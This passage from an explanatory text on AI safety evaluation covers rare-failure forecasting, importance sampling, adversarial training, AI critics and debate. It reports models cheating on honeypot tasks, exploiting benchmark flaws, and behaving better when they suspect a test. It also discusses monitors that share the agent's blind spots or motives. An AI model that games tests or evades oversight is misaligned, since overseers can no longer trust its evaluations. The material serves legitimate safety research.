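This means that −log p_n shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

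| Queries (n) | Probability exceeded by one query in n | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. Their main experiment used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. One Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each request. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

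The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model seem safer than it is.

Even if each query is unlikely to succeed, the total risk over many queries can be high, just as a tiny chance of catastrophe at each decision adds up over a million decisions.

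These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would be a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues expect it to extend well, but they warn that ten scores from one small sample may give a misleading line. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is acceptable for warning that a model needs more work, but it is a poor basis for promising that a disaster won't happen.

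### Sampling where failures are likely

Some failures are so rare that even this method has nothing to extrapolate from. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate the probability of such failures. Wu and Hilton were both at the Alignment Research Center, and Christiano advised the project.

Importance sampling deliberately tests the inputs that are most likely to cause a failure, then corrects for having chosen them. Let D(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. Then

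$$P(\text{failure}) = E_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ causes a failure}]\right]$$

where the last term is 1 if x causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the coding agent fails only on folder names that contain a certain unusual character, and it fails on 10% of those. Such names make up one in a million of its inputs, so its true failure rate is one in ten million. The engineers run 1,000 tests and use such names in half of them, which produces about 50 failures. Because these names are 500,000 times as common in the tests as in ordinary use, the engineers divide the number of failures by 500,000. They then divide by the 1,000 tests and get an estimated rate of one in ten million, which matches the true rate. With random inputs, they would have needed about ten million tests to see one failure.

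Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the rate of rare failures on three very small language models. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the model choosing one particular word fragment as its next output. They picked fragments that the models produced between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

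Searching for inputs that make a model fail works only if the search finds one, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code made from its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the chance of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A language model that misbehaved only when it saw a long secret password would pose a similar difficulty.

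They therefore also tried to estimate the probability without finding a failing input, using the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Their best method of this kind splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target fragment. The method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. It also assumes that the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee.

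The experiments do not closely resemble the failures that matter. Every input was a string of word fragments drawn independently of one another, and every failure was a single fragment, which a developer could simply block. A more serious failure, such as an agent wiping a database, may involve dozens of steps.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Work published in 2026 reaches rare events through a series of more common ones. Let s be a score for how close the model comes to failing, and let L₁ to L_K be rising thresholds, the last of which is the failure itself. With L₀ low enough that every run passes it,

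$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

If one run in ten passes each threshold, the probability of passing all nine is one in a billion. At each stage the program discards the runs that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. Since each stage involves only a one-in-ten event, the estimate can take thousands of runs instead of billions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this approach inside the network, varying the activations rather than the text, and uses the same kind of small models as Wu and Hilton. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination could do better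 because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better kind of error when the failure would be catastrophic.

The staged method relies on a simplified statistical description of the activations, so its estimates are wrong to the extent that real activations don't fit that description. Parulekar and Liu also found that importance sampling often fails to find any input that triggers the rarest outputs. It then gives an estimate of exactly zero, which is as misleading as a test that finds no failures. The 2024 comparison had adjusted for zeros using the true rates, which a developer with a real model wouldn't know.

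Both of these methods need access to the network's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the answers. Their program turns random numbers into prompts with the help of a second model's vocabulary, then moves in stages towards prompts that cause worse behaviour. If a share p₀ of the prompts survives each of m − 1 stages, and n_F of the N prompts in the last set cause the failure, the estimate is

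$$\hat p = p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n_F}{N}$$

With p₀ = 0.1, two completed stages and 30 failures among the last 100 prompts, the estimated rate is 0.3%.

The failures Eshra and colleagues studied were extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. They found severe cases in all 12 models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. But the estimates changed substantially when a different second model supplied the vocabulary, and users don't write prompts this way. The researchers present the figures as a common standard for comparing models and say that they don't show how often the failures occur in real use. OpenAI has a test that uses conversations much closer to real ones, but it cannot measure sufficiently rare behaviour.

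Rare failures can also come from the randomness in a model's answers, even when the prompt stays the same. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), physicists studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. To find such text, they sampled from a distorted version of the model:

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}$$

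Here p(y) is the model's usual probability of writing y, φ(y) measures how hard y is to read, and a negative λ makes difficult text more common. The formula has the same form as the solution to the RLHF objective, with −λφ in place of r/β. Rare-event sampling uses it to make unusual answers more common, as RLHF does for good answers. Dorman and colleagues note that freshly trained models often produce harmful text and that later training only makes it improbable. Such text still appears when enough people use the model.

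### Adversarial training

Estimating how likely a failure is doesn't remove it. Adversarial training tries to remove failures by searching for inputs that make the model fail and training it on them. Its success depends on finding the right failures before users encounter them.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea at Redwood Research on a deliberately simple task. One model continued a short story, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Any injury the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

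The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages to fool it. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the passages that succeeded. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples found so far.

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
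|---|---|---|
| Contractors with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Contractors without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Fooling the classifier took about twice as long after training, but 26 minutes is still very little time for an attacker. The failures that contractors found also seemed milder, such as a passage that only implied a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found more blatant failures because they searched in different ways.

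Ordinary testing could hardly detect any of this. The test set had 100,033 passages that nobody had written to fool the classifier, and 2,447 of them contained injuries. The best classifiers missed two injuries and the worst missed three, and by that measure the original was as good as the final version.

Much of the reliability came from a very strict threshold. The classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, which hardly mattered because the story model could write another. The coding agent's engineers might not accept a filter that blocked a quarter of harmless commands, since there may be only one sensible command to run.

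Later research has widened the search for failures but hasn't shown that it can find them all. Wu and Hilton say that training against one way of finding failures generally gives weak protection against others. They point to a newer method, latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations directly and trains it to behave well anyway. This can help even when nobody can find an input that causes the failure, but it protects only against the kinds of disturbance that developers try. Jones and colleagues add that a search can waste effort on failures too rare to matter and miss common ones elsewhere.

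A model can also learn from the training to recognise traps instead of learning not to misbehave. If every tempting opportunity to misbehave in training is a trap, either behaviour can earn a perfect score, and either would increase the time it takes to catch the model misbehaving.

### What a clean test assumes

All these methods require a known distribution of inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and importance sampling needs the input distribution D to calculate its weights. A phrase that appears in one test input in a million might appear in one real input in a thousand after somebody posts it online as a way to break the model. Failures caused by that phrase would then be a thousand times as common as estimated.

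The tests must also be independent. A company that writes 100 scenarios and tests 100 slightly different versions of each has run 10,000 tests. But if the versions of each scenario nearly always pass or fail together, those tests give little more information than 100 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3%, not 0.03%.

Wu and Hilton suggest covering unexpected inputs with a distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could encounter in use. Estimating whether a catastrophe ever happens on such a distribution could, in principle, expose a model that behaves well only in training. But many of the inputs would be nonsense, so "catastrophe" would have to mean something the model couldn't do by accident. The probabilities would also be far smaller than any that current methods have estimated.

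The other requirement is an evaluator who recognises a failure on seeing it. Ziegler and colleagues state this as an assumption and chose a task in which ordinary readers could spot the failures. Butler and Finelli noted that checking a program's answers often takes longer than producing them. If testing reveals only a share f of the real failures, then n tests without an apparent failure give a limit of

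$$p \approx \frac{3}{f n}$$

If an evaluator notices only one failure in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 clean tests rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or from 300,000 failures in a billion uses to three million. If evaluators always approve a certain kind of failure, such as a subtle security hole, no number of tests can set an upper limit on how often it occurs.

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose one action in a million is a real failure and an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. Ten million tests would produce about ten real failures among 10,000 false alarms, and someone would have to review them all.

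Replacing the evaluator with a formal definition of failure doesn't remove evaluator error. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code has bugs. Their methods could then estimate how often GPT-4 reports a bug, which may differ from how often the code has one.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike most conventional programs, a language model can often tell a test from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, f falls again, because some failures that would occur in real use don't occur during testing.

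Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. In the company's automated audit of its behaviour, an AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. The results appear in the model's system card, a report that Anthropic publishes with each new model, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

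| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of the same model and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The 43% and the 96% measure different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then decide that it probably isn't, or carry on in the same way regardless.

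As an extreme case, suppose the model behaved perfectly whenever it considered the possibility that it was being tested. Only 400 of every 10,000 tests could then reveal a failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 tests without one would be 0.75% instead of 0.03%. Even that would be optimistic if those 400 tests were unlike the situations where the model is most likely to misbehave.

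Anthropic instructs Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Evaluation awareness would not distort the tests if Claude always did this, so cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A model might behave better to pass the test, or worse because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real.

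A small experiment gives some idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a honeypot, a staged task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

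This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Another result is at least as worrying. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of a larger set of honeypots, but it exploited unintended flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have concluded that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, written by an OpenAI researcher and published in 2026, argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that experiments will soon reveal almost nothing new about how they would act if people couldn't control them. It predicts that developers will build more honeypots and that models will recognise them and behave well: "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." The researcher suspects that today's models may already be the most capable ones for which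 reassuring evidence deserves any trust.

If that is right, misbehaviour in a test still reveals a problem, but good behaviour is weaker evidence because the model may only have recognised the test. The Fable experiment suggests that tests still have some use. If the model had already been sure that the honeypot was a test and had behaved accordingly, one extra line could hardly have removed four-fifths of its cheating. But the previous version barely reacted to the line, so this can change within a single release.

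Developers can also learn from real use, where the inputs are genuine and a model is right to treat them as real. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, as a warning that a model is getting close to some harmful behaviour. This would help with failures that gradually become more likely, such as answers to increasingly clever requests for dangerous instructions. It would give little warning of a model that behaves well on every query until the one on which it can do the most harm.

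## AI critics and assistants that help people find errors

Running more tests doesn't help if evaluators approve the same kind of failure every time. A second AI, which researchers call a critic, might help by pointing out the failure, because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. A reviewer might need a day to find a security hole in ten thousand lines of code, but only a few minutes to confirm it once somebody has quoted the faulty line.

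### How a critic learns

An AI critic reads a question and an answer, and comments on what is wrong with the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes one that OpenAI built for summaries. Labelers summarised one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting, and criticised summaries that the model had written. The model learned to imitate the labelers' summaries and criticisms, and to predict whether people would find a criticism helpful.

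The researchers then asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Labelers who were shown up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could adopt or edit, found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. They found flaws in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% for labelers working alone.

People shown a list of criticisms might accept bad ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that its writer could later look for in the labelers' lists. Labelers found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help, so even with help they missed more than half of the flaws. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases (73% and 71%), so the labelers hadn't lowered their standards.

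McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, described the bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug they should have found, and the researchers trained the reward model on these rankings. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. The researchers suspect this is because people agree less about critiques when nobody has told them where the bug is.

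Contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't always know the software libraries involved.

The critic also found faults in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a labeler had rated "flawless". Contractors who saw its critiques marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for a second labeler without critiques. This comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% seems to cover only answers in which it had reported a problem.

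Planted bugs make training easier, but they can differ from the bugs that models make naturally. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers for circuit designs and found that artificial bugs concealed how often the reviewers missed real ones.

### Flaws found and flaws invented

A critic that makes more comments finds more bugs, but it also invents more bugs and raises more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. Their program generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

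$$r(c) + \lambda\, n(c)$$

Here r(c) is the reward model's score for critique c, n(c) is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is the weight given to extra comments. The researchers didn't know which value of λ would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the training for each value.

Contractors who started from the critic's draft often deleted some of its comments. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's. They contained fewer invented problems than the critic's reviews, but more than reviews that people wrote without the critic.

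OpenAI now runs an AI reviewer on every change to its own code. This reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, which helps it find more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), its developers give a rule for when a comment is worth showing. Let p be the chance that the comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if

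$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a reviewer's comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5 by breaking the engineer's concentration. A comment is then worth showing if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

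According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the public software project curl closed its bug bounty program after AI-generated submissions drove the share of genuine reports below 5%, which is under the threshold above. With the invented figures above, each report at that rate would waste nearly 12 minutes on average.

A threshold that suits ordinary bugs is much too high for critical ones. If a bug would do a million times as much damage as an ordinary one, then by the same formula a warning about it is worth checking even if its chance of being right is only one in four million. A reviewer tuned to avoid bothering engineers would omit such a warning.

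Recent tests show that these reviewers still miss many errors. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced known bugs in open-source Python projects to the changes that introduced them, then had AI reviewers examine 174 such changes. The best reviewers found about a third of the known bugs and nearly half of the most severe ones. The researchers had already removed bugs that a model judged impossible to detect from the code alone. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.2, is older than the one in the physics audit, so newer reviewers may well find more.

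One commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the product by its comments would think it was working well, because the comments don't include the bugs it missed.

Errors in the answer key can also make a critic look worse than it is. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated a study in which AI reviewers had rejected an average of 60.7% of programs labelled correct. The new reviewers rejected 20.3% under the original scoring but only 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels, because many of the apparent false alarms were real bugs. Some of the original checking code had never run its tests, and 79 programs that passed a later audit of the labels also had defects.

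### Sensing a flaw and naming it

A critic has to explain what is wrong with an answer, because a person can't check a bare verdict. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could recognise flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. Larger models were better at both, but the gap between the two abilities showed no clear sign of closing. The models seemed to have relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their criticisms.

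*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tests error-finding on harder material, using five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other specialist fields. Experts had either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its errors. A model had to judge whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the error.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. On the medical problems, the best model named the error in 80% of the flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a clinician working alone. Several clinicians produced the answer key, so a group would probably have done better than one. On the science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as other models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the errors.

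The hardest cases were arguments that gave the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them and the human experts in 26%, though the experts disagreed about what the faults were. Scoring only the final verdict would have counted all of these arguments as correct.

The same difference may help explain why the circuit reviewers rarely missed a bug, while the best code reviewers found only a third of the bugs. A reviewer can reject a faulty circuit without knowing what is wrong with it, and the circuit reviewers also rejected many correct designs. *RTLReviewBench* advises teams to verify a reviewer's explanation.

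### What an experiment should measure

Even a good criticism helps oversight only if it improves the evaluator's verdict. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) says that researchers should measure how accurate evaluators become, and that how helpful they find the critic matters little to him in itself. His team at OpenAI measured accuracy this way by asking people to judge whether programs were correct without being able to run them. Those with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'".

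Measuring accuracy requires someone who knows the right answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which uses a model that is better at a task than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or their writings, and experts only grade the final result. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone may be in with future systems, except that experts can still check whether they succeeded.

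Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts and people could only chat with the model. One task used exam questions in specialist subjects. The other used questions about a 5,000-word story, with a limit of five minutes, which is too short to read it. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without. These are the average scores:

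| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model clearly beat both the model alone and people alone, but still scored well below the experts. Even when the participants' combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence (99%), it was right only 81% of the time.

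The scores come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for doing better alone than the model did, because the design requires participants who need the model's help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question. Overseers of a superhuman system could not get this feedback, but the participants' accuracy hardly improved over time.

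Leike points out that sandwiching requires experts who know more than the model, and eventually there will be none. Trying an action to see what happens is no substitute when the action might hurt someone. Like Mitchell and colleagues, he suggests planting flaws in a model's work to see how often evaluators notice them. Nobody has to know how good the original was, because the altered version is almost certainly worse. Developers can also train a model to insert the subtlest and most serious flaws it can. All such tests depend on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones.

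### Evaluators who trust the answer they are checking

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) offer a less encouraging explanation of the exam results. They suspect that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. As a rough calculation, people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest from four options would score 57%, as the participants did alone. If they instead accepted the answers of a model that is right 66% of the time on the questions they didn't know, they would score 80% without detecting any of its mistakes.

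The real gain would be smaller, because the model probably also does best on the questions people can answer. The gain disappears once the model can answer every question that people can.

The researchers looked for signs of this in the original transcripts. Participants who answered an exam question correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and participants did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the model were the main source of the gain, longer conversations should have helped. This evidence is only suggestive, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers.

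The story questions showed no such pattern, and the explanation doesn't fit them, because people who hadn't read the story couldn't already know the answers. According to Bowman and colleagues, participants asked the model for quotations and checked them against the text. The exam candidates mostly had nothing to check the model's claims against.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, which few participants could answer unaided. Each question had two options, and the model was right 75% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, describes the earlier experiment in full. After making a first guess, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read arguments the model had written for both options.

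Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who saw both arguments scored 73% and those who didn't scored 69%, a difference that could have been due to chance. However, those who saw both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

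The later experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

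The research questions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, so neither group beat the model's 75%. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and on average more confident still after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant, after struggling with a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." The research still helped somewhat, because it moved people further towards correct answers than towards wrong ones.

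Recchia and colleagues say these results apply only to simple methods, non-expert judges and questions with two options. The models are also old. Even so, Recchia and colleagues usefully recommend comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answer. Researchers should also let evaluators see that answer first, because real evaluators will usually know or guess what the model claims.

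### When the critic has the same blind spots

An evaluator who relies on a critic also needs it to make different mistakes from the model it checks. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues report that engineers change their code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes and 53% of those on human-written ones. They conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, but these rates don't capture bugs that both the writer and the reviewer overlook. Trębacz and colleagues also found that cutting the reviewer's thinking time hurt its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code.

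Some blind spots in AI self-correction are easy to remove. The models tested in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) could correct certain errors in text that seemed to come from someone else, but left an average of 64.5% of those errors uncorrected in their own output. Adding a phrase that signals a correction reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. A separate critic that reads the answer as someone else's work may avoid the blind spot altogether, but it won't help with factual errors that both the writer and the critic would make.

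Using a different company's model as the critic should reduce the overlap in errors but doesn't eliminate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. This is more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, critics will become less independent while people rely on them more.

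Even a modest correlation matters a lot. Suppose that two AI overseers each accept a false claim with probability a, and that their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both accept it is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = a^2 + \rho\, a(1-a)$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in two models' outputs. With that value, the formula gives:

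| Each accepts | Both accept, if independent | Both accept, if ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.26% |

The correlation doubles the number of false claims that get past both overseers when each is wrong one time in five, and multiplies it by 26 when each is wrong one time in a hundred. So as overseers become more accurate, a larger share of the remaining error is error they have in common.

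Adding critics helps less than one would expect from their number. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a claim that the encryption software OpenSSL had a vulnerability, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. One practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist.

### Critics and critical decisions

Critics can reduce evaluator error when they can point to a flaw and a person can confirm it. They help much less with rare failures. If a critic raises the share of failures that evaluators recognise from 27% to 45%, as happened with the misleading summaries, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 clean tests falls from 0.11% to 0.07%. Even a perfect critic couldn't bring it below 0.03%, the limit set by the rule of three, because a critic improves the judgement of each test without adding tests.

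A critic could do more by reviewing every action just before the agent carries it out. Ten human reviewers have about 65 seconds for each of the coding agent's decisions. If a critic flagged 5.9% of them, roughly the rate at which Farrag's reviewers rejected correct programs, the ten humans would have about 18 minutes for each flagged decision, long enough to notice that a command would destroy the backups.

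The company would then depend on the critic to flag the ten critical decisions. The critic's reliability on those decisions would be as hard to test as the agent's, because real examples are rare. If the agent errs in an unfamiliar situation, the critic may err too, particularly if they share the same underlying model.

Leike is more optimistic about deliberate misbehaviour. He argues that if catching a harmful action is easier than hiding one, a monitor that uses its full abilities should catch an agent of about the same size. He accepts that the agent could wait for a rare opportunity, but says it would have to use some of its abilities on every task to decide whether the moment had come. The argument depends on the monitor using its full abilities, and a monitor that is a copy of the agent may have the same reasons to let the action through.

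Some flaws are also hard to confirm even after a critic describes them. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code, and they warn that real bugs can span many lines and be difficult to explain. If a critic objects that a long research argument rests on a bad assumption, and the model that wrote the argument disagrees, a non-expert may be unable to tell which is right. One response is to have the two models debate, with a person as the judge.

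## Debate and decomposition for questions too hard to judge directly

Debate is one of several methods that replace a question too hard for anyone to judge directly with smaller questions that people can judge. In the simplest of these methods, which have no opponents, a person splits the question, gives the parts to AI assistants and works out an answer from their replies.

### Splitting a question into parts

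Suppose an evaluator has ten minutes to decide whether a ten-thousand-line change to a program adds a security hole. The evaluator can't read the whole change in that time, but may be able to ask ten copies of an AI assistant ten narrower questions, such as whether every function in one file checks its inputs, and reach a verdict from the answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as factored cognition, in which each part has to be small enough for a person to solve in a manageable time.

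Christiano, Shlegeris and Dario Amodei turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification in 2018. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises it as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. The evaluator answers many questions with help from, say, ten copies of the current model, and developers then train a new model to give the same answers unaided. In the next round the evaluator works with ten copies of the new model, each of which can do alone roughly what a person with ten assistants did before. After four rounds, one answer can represent 10,000 small judgements, though nobody has looked at more than ten at a time.

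The weakness is that all of those judgements may matter. If a conclusion needs 1,000 small answers to be right, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. Each round of training also adds errors, because the new model copies the old answers imperfectly.

Leike and other researchers at DeepMind proposed a similar method, recursive reward modelling, in the same year. It keeps the reward model from RLHF but gives the raters AI assistants. Developers first train these assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided, such as explaining what a function does or finding an input that crashes it. Raters then use the assistants to judge a coding agent's work, and developers train the agent's reward model on those ratings. The trained agent can then help people judge something harder. A single critic that reviews code for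 a human rater is one level of such a scheme.

Amplification trains a model to copy the answers of a person with assistants, whereas recursive reward modelling trains it to produce answers that such a person rates highly. A model trained on ratings can therefore find good answers that the person would never have thought of, but it can also find answers that exploit the person's mistakes. Any mistake that survives at one level affects the ratings at the next.

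### How a debate narrows the question

Debate saves effort by examining only the part of an answer that is in dispute. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic rules. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and training reinforces whatever wins. The two agents can be copies of one model, as in the version that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

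Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and an agent that abandons its line, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses. Proponents hope that if both agents always raise the strongest point available, the outcome of this one line will match the outcome of all the others.

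Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how one check can settle a large question. Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range, Bob picks the half where he thinks the count is wrong, and they repeat this until one number is left:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | True split |
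|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 |
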